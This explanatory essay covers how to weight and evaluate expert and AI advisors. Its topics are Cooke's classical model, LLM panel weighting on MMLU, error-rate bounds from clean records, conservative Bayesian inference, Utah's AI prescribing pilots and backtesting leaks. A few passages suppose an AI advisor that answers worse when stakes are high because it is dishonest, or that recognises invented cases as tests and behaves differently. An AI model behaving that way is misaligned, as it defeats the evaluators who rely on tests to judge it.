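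Small differences in score mean much less. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two experts who differ only in their median estimates on four of ten questions. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. The score also assumes that the questions are independent.

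Cooke scores the whole set of answers at once because he objects to adding up Brier scores question by question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) repeats his example of someone who gives every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads. That person's total Brier score is the same after 50 heads and 50 tails as after 100 heads. An average Brier score is therefore a poor test of one advisor's calibration, but it can still compare advisors. If all 100 tosses came up heads, a rival who always said 90 percent would have a better average, 0.01 instead of 0.25.

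An expert could be well calibrated simply by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question it is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/uₖ),

where uₖ is the share of all plausible values that interval k covers. The plausible values span every expert's range, plus a margin of 10 percent on each side. If the answer is a percentage and anything from 0 to 100 is plausible, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

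Each expert's combined score is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and their weight is proportional to it. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the weighted combination of the experts' answers score best on the calibration questions. With a cutoff, experts get the best expected score in the long run by answering honestly.

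Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions before government reports gave the answers, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. They also answered 41 questions of interest. Nobody can check the answers to some of these, which asked what the figures would have been if ocean-going ships had never been able to reach the lakes.

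The two best-calibrated experts scored 0.45 and 0.10 for calibration, and nobody else scored above 0.001. These two got weights of 65 and 35 percent, and the other seven got none. The expert with the most informative answers to the questions of interest had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. On the calibration questions, the weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, while an equally weighted combination of all nine experts scored 0.04. On the questions of interest, the two combinations gave similar central estimates, but the equally weighted combination's ranges were 34 percent wider on average.

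### Better on old questions than on new ones

Few experts are this well calibrated. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts, or 27 percent, had a calibration score above 0.05, their threshold for statistical accuracy. About a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert passed the threshold.

Weighting by performance seemed to solve the problem. In 32 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted combination had a better combined score than the equally weighted one, typically by a factor of 3.4. In 15 studies, the method gave all the weight to a single expert. (A variant in which an expert's weight also changes from question to question won in 31.)

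But this comparison was in-sample, meaning that it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fair test needs new questions, and none of the 33 studies has answers to its questions of interest. Colson and Cooke therefore used a form of cross-validation. They calculated weights from 80 percent of a study's calibration questions, tested them on the other 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split (45 for a study with ten questions).

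Performance weights still beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. However, their typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Their average calibration score was about three-quarters that of equal weights, and they scored higher overall only because their answers were about twice as informative.

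Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since experts in the same study often differ by factors of thousands. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. An engineer who sets a levee's height by the top of the range may prefer a range that is too wide over one that is too narrow.

Some earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. They removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. In one test, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Another found no significant difference across 40 studies.

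Cooke replies that removing a question shifts weight away from the experts who gave its correct answer a high probability. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80 percent chance, another always gives it 20 percent, and half of ten tosses come up heads. If each expert's weight depends on the probability they gave to the results, the two get equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50 percent chance. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance.

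This example shows that the test can be unfair to the weights, but it depends on the tosses coming out exactly even. When a fair coin comes up mostly heads, the same test makes the weights look better than they are. So the example doesn't prove that the test is unfair on average.

Performance weights helped most when a study had a good expert. If its best expert passed the 0.05 threshold, the typical advantage on new questions was a factor of 1.54, and otherwise it was 1.14. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions made no detectable difference, though no study had more than 17 questions.

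In every split, the questions used to set the weights came from the same collection as the questions used to test them. This kind of cross-validation can't show whether good performance carries over to different kinds of questions.

### What makes a question relevant

According to Hanea and Nane, one of the model's main assumptions is that performance on calibration questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. They prefer calibration questions on the same subject whose answers arrive only after the experts have replied. If the question of interest is what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good calibration question is about recent years that an official report will cover next month. Their last resort is a question about the past in a neighbouring subject.

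Sometimes test questions can only come from a neighbouring subject. When a parasite turned up in a species of oyster it had not infected before, there were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a different parasite in the same oyster.

The form of the question also matters. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities. A record of yes-or-no forecasts may therefore be a weak guide to how well an advisor estimates amounts.

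General-knowledge questions are a poor test of experts. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on questions like the population of Venice, and their results on such questions don't predict their results in their own field. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, say that calibration questions should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert can't form a judgment, and that at least two people who know the field should review them. They also warn that even good questions don't guarantee that weighting experts by performance will beat weighting them equally.

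### What happened with irrelevant questions

Relevant questions take a lot of work to find, so analysts are tempted to use less relevant ones. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested the effect of this by using calibration sets with many questions that analysts would ordinarily consider outside the field. They then compared performance weights with equal weights on questions not used to set the weights.

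Performance weights again had the better combined score but not the better calibration. Weights based on irrelevant questions did about as well as weights based on relevant ones. But the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and in-sample results did not accurately predict how well the combinations would do on new irrelevant questions. Hemming and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't find relevant questions should use equal weights and look for other ways to improve the judgments.

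This advice is consistent with the finding that irrelevant questions worked about as well as relevant ones, because the relevant questions had not worked very well either. Neither kind improved calibration, so the better combined score must have come from more informative answers. How wide a range people give may be partly a personal habit, which can carry over from fisheries to finance even when knowledge does not. If two experts have the same calibration score and one is always twice as informative, that expert gets two-thirds of the weight whatever the questions are about.

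The result may also be due to chance. Studies that use the classical model usually have only 10 to 15 calibration questions, and weights based on so few may be too erratic to show the benefit of relevant questions. Either way, the result is not good evidence that an expert's knowledge of one field can be tested with questions from another. Weighting experts equally at least avoids the work of writing calibration questions, and it doesn't exclude most of a panel for reasons that may have nothing to do with the subject.

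Equal weighting requires a panel of advisors. For someone with a single AI advisor, the closest equivalent is to ignore a track record on unrelated subjects and do whatever they would have done without the advisor.

### Weighting a panel of language models

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that the evidence that performance weights beat equal weights comes from estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events. AI advisors often give probabilities, and Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's idea to them in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*.

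Zheng and Zhang asked language models for the probability of each option on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten. In each subject, they used a random 20 percent of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and they repeated this with five random splits.

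A model's weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, or exp(s), where s is the average logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gives the correct answer 80 percent therefore gets twice the weight of one that always gives it 40 percent. These weights penalize poor performance much less than Cooke's, since there is no cutoff and no separate information score. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a quarter of the weight of a perfect one.

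The main comparison is between subject-specific weights, which use only calibration questions from the same subject, and global weights, which use calibration questions from all subjects. The mixed panel had seven models of varying strength, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open-weight models.

| Method (mixed panel) | Correct on MMLU | Correct on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92.10% | 83.81% |
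| Majority vote | 92.27% | 84.22% |
| Global weights | 93.27% | 86.99% |
| Subject-specific weights | 94.27% | 87.78% |
| Best single model | 93.50% | 87.97% |

Matching the subject added 1.0 percentage point on MMLU and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the harder benchmark, most of the gain over equal weights came from giving the models unequal weights at all, not from matching the subject. The best single model still did slightly better than the panel there, but the panel made only about half as many confident mistakes. An equally weighted panel made about as few.

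In a panel of three strong models, subject-specific weights gained 1.2 points over global weights on MMLU-Pro but lost 0.1 on MMLU.

Subject-specific weights helped more when Zheng and Zhang deliberately made the models' skills uneven by adding five artificial models to three real ones. In one test, the artificial models were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The panel answered 89 percent of economics questions correctly with subject-specific weights, 85 percent with global weights and 67 percent with equal weights. In another test, each artificial model was accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere. Over all subjects, the panel answered 94 percent of questions correctly with subject-specific weights, 93 percent with equal weights and 89 percent with global weights. Weighting models by their average record can therefore be worse than weighting them equally when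 their skill varies a great deal between subjects.

Subject-specific weights also need more calibration questions. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed panel gave these results:

| Calibration questions per subject | Global weights | Subject-specific weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.52% | 85.85% |
| 50 | 86.78% | 87.42% |

With five questions per subject, the larger but less relevant record was the better guide. If there are ten subjects, for example, global weights are based on 50 questions, and each set of subject-specific weights is based on only five. Small records may also help explain why relevance made so little difference for human experts, who usually answer closer to five questions than 50.

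The test's conditions favoured a close match, because the calibration questions were a random sample of the exam questions that the panel went on to answer. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over if the calibration questions don't reflect the real ones.

### Varying the stakes instead of the subject

Hemming and colleagues varied the subject of the questions, as did Zheng and Zhang, but none of these studies varied the stakes. Zheng and Zhang's exam questions had no real consequences. The results give some reason to match the subject when there are enough questions, but they are not evidence for or against matching the stakes.

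A test of stakes would have to change how much the answer matters and keep everything else the same. River levels would be a good subject. Each week, an evaluator could ask several AI advisors how likely the water at each of many gauges is to pass a marked level within five days. The evaluator would pair each gauge just upstream of a town with one upstream of empty pasture, on a river of similar size that floods about as often. The evaluator would also set each consequence weight in advance, based on the people and buildings at risk.

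The evaluator would then rank the advisors separately by their records at pasture gauges, at town gauges, and on equally serious questions about another subject, such as disease outbreaks. The evaluator would check which ranking best predicts the advisors' scores on new forecasts for towns. If the pasture record predicts those scores as well as an equally long town record does, matching by stakes only discards evidence. If the outbreak record predicts them better than the pasture record does, matching the stakes matters more than matching the subject.

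Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an advisor gives the correct answer a probability above 50 percent on 90 percent of pasture questions and 85 percent of town questions. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power, in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, takes about 540 independent questions of each kind. Rivers could supply that many, although one storm can affect dozens of gauges, and questions about those gauges would not be independent. The pairing would also be imperfect, because rivers near towns tend to have more dams and better flood maps.

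A less demanding version would ask each question twice, in separate conversations, once for a user deciding whether to move a picnic and once for a user deciding whether to evacuate a campsite. If the higher stakes changed 7.5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and 2.5 percent from wrong to right, about 245 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. This would show whether an advisor answers differently when told that more is at stake, but not whether consequential questions are harder in themselves. An advisor that recognized the campsite as fictional might also treat it like the picnic.

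## When consequential questions are too few

An advisor that has never been wrong on a high-stakes question may still have answered too few of them to show much. If its true error rate is e and the questions are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below e, an evaluator needs a run so long that this chance is at most 5 percent:

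n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that an advisor's error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 questions answered without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n error-free answers rule out error rates above about 3/n. One mistake raises the first figure from 299 to 473. The 2,995 questions are necessary when the loss from a safe alternative is only a thousandth of the loss from a wrong answer.

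Few organizations face that many decisions of the highest consequence. A manufacturer that considers four recalls a year would need 75 years to collect 299. An official who decides once a year whether to evacuate a town would need about 3,000 years to collect 2,995. Even 1,000 hospitals pooling their records, with one such question each a year, would need more than three months to reach 299, which is too long if the developer releases a new version every three months. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying groups of AI agents, warns that a reliability bound applies to one mix of tasks and one set of model versions. The bound therefore stops applying as soon as a team upgrades a model.

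How much a second opinion can make up for a short track record depends on how often both advisors are wrong on the same question. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 percent of questions, a rate that would take 29,956 error-free answers to show directly. But if one advisor is wrong in a fifth of the cases where the other is, both are wrong on 0.2 percent of questions, 20 times as many. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* criticizes calculations that assume independence because the result looks reassuring and gives no sign when the assumption is false.

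### What engineers concluded about aircraft and cars

Safety engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means at most one per billion flight hours. Confirming this with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop.

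Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, write that researchers in the 1990s concluded that operation alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability before a system enters service. Some requirements are so strict that a system could fall short of them and still pass any feasible test.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles driven. The RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. According to Strigini, 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

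For design faults, Western aviation authorities require developers to follow demanding practices rather than provide statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument, one about how well the developer built the system and one based on independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider the British approach more realistic, though they note that nuclear systems usually have less extreme targets because each is only one of several layers of protection.

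Arguments from good practice can also be wrong, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much this possibility can add to the risk. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10 percent have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model then accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was mistaken. If a modest backup argument gives good reason to think that even a wrongly certified model would have an accident on no more than one flight in 10,000, the risk drops to about 1 in 100,000.

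Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case of a failed safety claim. They argue that people should assume the highest risk in early operation and lower their estimate as the system runs without accidents.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with a new record. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible error rate, and updates that prior using the record. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on the prior when the record contains few or no errors. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a cautious version, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states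 only the beliefs they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for bounding an error rate. Suppose a hospital needs an advisor whose error rate on a certain kind of serious question is below 1 percent.

The hospital first states a partial belief. It is 90 percent confident that the advisor has met its developer's target, an error rate of at most 0.1 percent. It has no view on how far below 0.1 percent the rate might be, or how high it might be if the advisor has missed the target.

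The worst prior that fits this belief puts the whole 90 percent at an error rate of exactly 0.1 percent, because an advisor with that rate is less likely to produce a clean record than a better one. It puts the other 10 percent just above 1 percent, where an advisor is not good enough but errs so rarely that a test can easily miss it.

Updating this prior after n error-free answers gives the hospital's confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent:

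0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95 percent after 83 answers. Any other prior that fits the hospital's belief would give at least as much confidence. The number needed depends strongly on how confident the hospital was at the start:

| Confidence beforehand that the target is met | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

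A hospital with weak prior beliefs therefore needs more than the 299 answers that the ordinary calculation requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same for self-driving cars. Someone who began only 10 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 476 million fatality-free miles, rather than 275 million, to be 95 percent sure that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who began 90 percent confident would need 69 million.

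After a single mistake, no later record can restore any confidence if the hospital allows that the advisor might be perfect. The worst prior now puts the 90 percent at an error rate of zero, which the mistake rules out. If the hospital is instead sure that every advisor's error rate is at least 1 in 10,000, it can regain confidence, but it needs 539 answers in total instead of 83.

The weak point is the initial 90 percent confidence. For cars, it could come from simple safety systems that stop the vehicle and that engineers can check by conventional methods. An AI advisor seldom has an equivalent, except perhaps a hard limit on what it can recommend. The 83 answers only raise the hospital's confidence from 90 to 95 percent, so most of its final confidence comes from that initial figure.

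An assumption that looks harmless can greatly shorten the clean record an assessor requires. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free uses are needed for a 99 percent chance that the next 46 uses will also be free of failures. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the answer is 46,861, about ten times as many.

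Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a growing run of successes eventually lowers an assessor's confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and has too little confidence to begin with. The assessor begins to suspect that a very long run came from easy conditions and is therefore weak evidence of reliability under hard ones.

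An advisor's record should also separate a mistaken yes from a mistaken no. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a car's safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred, and assumes the worst, can still be too optimistic. In one of their examples, restoring the lost confidence takes about 1,000 times as many clean results when the analysis distinguishes the two kinds of failure as when it doesn't.

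### Borrowing evidence from other conditions

Most advisors have a long record on ordinary questions, and discarding it seems wasteful. Engineers have the same problem when a system moves to a new setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors tend to either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. They propose an intermediate approach based on conservative Bayesian inference.

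Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Dangerous combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14 percent of winter situations but only 9 percent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. On that basis, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter data helps less and less, because it cannot remove the remaining 10 percent doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer.

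The corresponding belief about an AI advisor would be that it does no worse on high-stakes questions than on ordinary ones, which is much harder to defend than the claim that summer driving is easier. Lopez and colleagues did find that AI systems repeated potentially fatal suggestions less often than mild ones, but this is only one kind of error.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a simpler way to combine the two records, and it doesn't require the high-stakes questions to be easier. Actuaries use a version of it to set premiums for customers with short claims histories. The estimated error rate at high stakes is

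Z × (error rate on matched questions) + (1 − Z) × (error rate on ordinary questions), where Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of matched questions, and k measures how closely performance in the two bands is related. We set k = v/τ², where v is the variance of the result on a single question and τ is the typical gap between an advisor's true error rates in the two bands. The smaller the typical gap, the larger k is, and the more matched questions it takes for the matched record to outweigh the ordinary one.

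Suppose an advisor was wrong on 2 percent of thousands of ordinary questions and on 2 of 20 high-stakes questions (10 percent). The variance v is about 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If the typical gap is 2 percentage points, k is 0.0196/0.02² = 49 and Z is 20/(20 + 49), or about 0.29. The estimated error rate on high-stakes questions is then 4.3 percent.

| Typical gap between the bands | k | Weight on the matched record | Estimated error rate |
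|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 196 | 9% | 2.7% |
| 2 points | 49 | 29% | 4.3% |
| 4 points | 12 | 62% | 7.0% |
| 10 points | 2 | 91% | 9.3% |

If the safe alternative is better whenever the error rate exceeds 5 percent, the decision depends on whether the typical gap is 2 points or 4. An evaluator can try to estimate the gap from other advisors with records in both bands. But if each has only 20 high-stakes answers, luck alone moves its measured error rate by about 3 points, so measuring a 2-point gap takes many advisors.

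The formula also assumes this advisor's gap is ordinary. That assumption fails if the advisor behaves differently when stakes are high, either because it is dishonest or because important questions trigger a flaw that minor ones don't. Suppose the typical gap is 2 points and the advisor gets its first three high-stakes questions wrong. The estimate rises only to 7.7 percent, although anyone looking at the record would conclude that something had gone badly wrong.

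An evaluator can consider separately the possibility that the advisor does worse when stakes are high, much as Strigini does with mistaken certification. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the advisor gets half of all high-stakes questions wrong. Answers to ordinary questions don't change that probability, but five correct answers to high-stakes questions reduce it to about 0.2 percent. A very short stakes-matched record can therefore show that a large change in behaviour is very unlikely, though it can't rule out a small one.

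### Relying on an advisor in stages

Another response to a thin record is to seek assurance over a shorter period. Before using an advisor for the next month, an organization needs to know only that the advisor will probably avoid serious mistakes that month. It can decide about the following month later.

Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* explains that certification of aircraft software can proceed in stages. A new model enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests need to justify only the first six months or so of service. Those months then help to justify the next six, when more planes are flying. Bishop and colleagues calculate how long each stage can be. The assessor states how confident they are that the system will never make a particular mistake, and the worst-case method gives the number of further uses that will be free of that mistake with 95 percent confidence.

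| Confidence beforehand that the mistake never happens | Further uses supported, as a multiple of past clean uses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 |

After 1,000 clean answers, a hospital that began 92 percent confident can ask roughly 5,000 more questions. These last 100 days at 50 questions a day, but only one day at 5,000. A car maker can add vehicles gradually, but even if its fleet grows at a constant rate, one clean year supports only about another year and a half. An AI advisor can gain a million users overnight, so the organization has to limit the number of questions as well as the time between reviews.

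*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides on self-driving cars, concludes that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". It argues that testing cars on the road without a safety driver is unsafe, even with a gradual start. The objection is weaker for advice, because a qualified person can check each answer before anyone acts on it. If that person would notice the mistakes, the early stages need not put anyone at risk.

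### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a trial along these lines, in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks samples (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The trial lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

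If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 percent. If they find none in 500, the bound falls to 0.6 percent. These bounds cover only errors that the physicians would notice. If they miss one error in five, the second bound rises to about 0.75 percent. A harmful mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 also has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases.

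For an acne cream, 0.6 percent may well be good enough, because a poor choice usually does little lasting harm. The most delicate step is at patient 100, when the physician starts reviewing prescriptions after they are issued instead of before. By the method of Bishop and colleagues, a physician who has seen 100 clean cases must also have started with about 91 percent confidence to be 95 percent sure that the next 400 patients would include no mistake.

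The stages increase the system's independence but not the stakes, so even 10,000 good acne prescriptions would not show that it was ready to prescribe insulin.

An earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, comes closer to matching. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent at random after that. If they found no errors in the first 250, that would put the error rate for that class below 1.2 percent. Ten classes with no errors would put the combined rate below 0.12 percent, but that bound would not apply to each class separately, since a single class could account for all the errors.

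Checking a sample of renewals afterwards is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and physicians check a tenth of all renewals, they will see the first wrong one after about 10,000 renewals on average, when the system has made about ten such mistakes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that three months after the pilot began, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

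### Simulated high-stakes cases

If real cases are scarce, an evaluator can invent some. Car makers already do this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The paper treats simulated driving without failures as a reason for more confidence before road tests, not as extra road miles.

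The same approach can estimate how many real questions simulated ones can replace when testing an AI advisor. Suppose an evaluator is 80 percent confident that an advisor's results on simulated cases carry over to real ones, and needs to be 95 percent confident that its real error rate is below 1 percent. After 1,000 simulated cases without an error, which suggest a rate below 0.3 percent, conservative Bayesian inference still requires 222 real questions answered without an error. That number falls to 160 after 10,000 simulated cases, and to 156 after an unlimited number. Making the simulations more realistic would reduce it much further. If the evaluator were 90 percent confident in them, 77 real questions would be enough after 10,000 simulated cases.

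Realism is hard to achieve. A simulated emergency can include only the dangers its designers thought of. The advisor may know the outcomes of historical cases from training, or recognize an invented case as a test. When advice would change events, the right answer depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, and that a reconstruction of what would have happened otherwise depends on the model behind it. A simulated flood used to test advice on whether a town should evacuate has the same limitation.

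These doubts weaken successes as evidence more than failures, so simulated cases are better for rejecting advisors than for approving them. An advisor that handles 1,000 invented emergencies well may still fail in a real one, but if it recommends something disastrous in a plausible invented case, the evaluator has found a real flaw.

Simulated cases can also help with partial pooling, which needs an estimate of how much performance changes with stakes. An evaluator can get that estimate by comparing error rates on paired cases like the picnic and the campsite. If the simulation makes both versions too easy by about the same amount, much of that distortion cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one error rate from the other. With 1,000 cases of each kind and error rates around 2 percent, the evaluator could measure the gap to within about 1.2 percentage points. Twenty real cases would be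 too few for that precision.

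## When answers take years or never come

Many consequential questions are answered late or never. Nobody can say for decades whether a new dam will last 50 years. If an advisor warns that an old dam is about to fail and the town reinforces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed otherwise. People may never agree whether the region would have been better off without the dam.

### Records made of quick questions

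An evaluator can leave open questions out of a stake-weighted score until they resolve, but the score may then cover only a small share of the total weight. Suppose an advisor answers 200 questions. Half resolve within a month and half after ten years, and each slow question has 20 times the weight of a quick one. After a year, the score covers half of the questions but only 1/21 of the total weight, or about 5 percent. An evaluator who publishes a stake-weighted score should therefore also publish the share of the weight that is still open.

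Questions that resolve quickly may also be easier. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting systems, sorts questions by how uncertain the systems' consensus forecast is and how much the systems disagree. Neither measure requires the answer, so an evaluator could use both to compare open questions with resolved ones. If the open questions are more uncertain, the track record probably makes the advisor look better than it is.

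The paper also adjusts for which questions each system answered, by subtracting the systems' average Brier score on each question. Suppose one advisor scores 0.08 on quick questions where the average is 0.10, and another scores 0.20 on slow questions where the average is 0.25. The first has the better raw score, but the second beats the average on its questions by 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the first. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how the first advisor would do on slow questions.

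Deadlines cause a different distortion, because a "yes" can arrive early but a "no" is certain only at the deadline. Suppose an advisor gives each of 1,000 old bridges a 10 percent chance of closing within five years, and 20 close each year, as it expected. After one year, only the questions about the 20 closed bridges have resolved, and the advisor's average Brier score on them is 0.81. After five years, its average over all 1,000 bridges is 0.09. Scoring the closures first is outcome weighting again. The evaluator should wait until the five years are up, or ask at the start for the chance that each bridge will close within one year, so that all 1,000 forecasts can be scored together when that year ends.

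### Scoring late answers early

An early indicator is something that resolves soon and bears on the late outcome. One kind is a shorter deadline, and another is a warning sign, such as heavy seepage through a dam. An advisor might put the chance of heavy seepage within two years at 30 percent, and the chance of failure within 20 years at 20 percent if the seepage occurs and 2 percent if it doesn't. Its overall forecast of failure is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 percent.

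After two years, the evaluator can score the 30 percent forecast of seepage but not the other two numbers. A rival that also gives seepage a 30 percent chance, but puts the risk of failure at 2 percent with or without it, gets the same early score despite its lower overall forecast of failure. The early score therefore shows how well an advisor predicts seepage, but not whether it understands how seepage affects the risk of failure.

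The evaluator can check the missing link for dams against older dams that leaked, but there may be nothing to check it against for events without precedent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes catastrophes that could end humanity as a subject with extreme stakes, slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

A different kind of early score compares the forecast with a later, better-informed one. If the advisor believes the probability is q and reports p, and the later forecast is r, its expected penalty is

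E[(p − r)²] = (p − E[r])² + Var(r).

The advisor therefore does best by reporting what it expects the later forecast to be. If the later forecasters will know everything the advisor knows and will reason correctly, that expectation is q, so the advisor does best by reporting honestly. But if it expects them to be 10 percentage points too optimistic, its best report is also 10 points too optimistic.

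### Testing on past events

Evaluators can avoid the wait by asking an AI model about events that happened after its training data ends, while letting it search only documents from before that date. This method, often called backtesting, gives results at once, but it cannot test current models on long forecasts. In December 2026, evaluators can test a model whose training data ends in January 2026 on forecasts of at most 11 months. A ten-year test would need a model trained only on text from before 2017.

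Even short tests can leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10 percent of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. As with the bridges, the remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have arrived by the test date.

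Writing the questions afterwards causes other problems. News articles mostly report things that happened, and in one dataset based on them, weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Nobody would have asked some of the questions beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Questions that people would have asked can also be left out. If a company closes early in the year, few later articles mention it, so a test based on those articles is unlikely to include a question about its autumn revenue, which an investor would have wanted to know.

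Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when restricted to old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only pages from January to September 2024, one result highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Filters can remove such pages, but they can't remove the influence of later events on how a search engine ranks old ones. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. An evaluator can avoid much of this by using a fixed archive and a simple search method that contains no later knowledge, but the search results will be worse.

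A model's stated cutoff date is also unreliable. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ordinarily responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When a prompt said that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that month. The press had already discussed in October a possible visit, so the answer may have been a guess. A buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff helps, and using only events after the model's release is safer.

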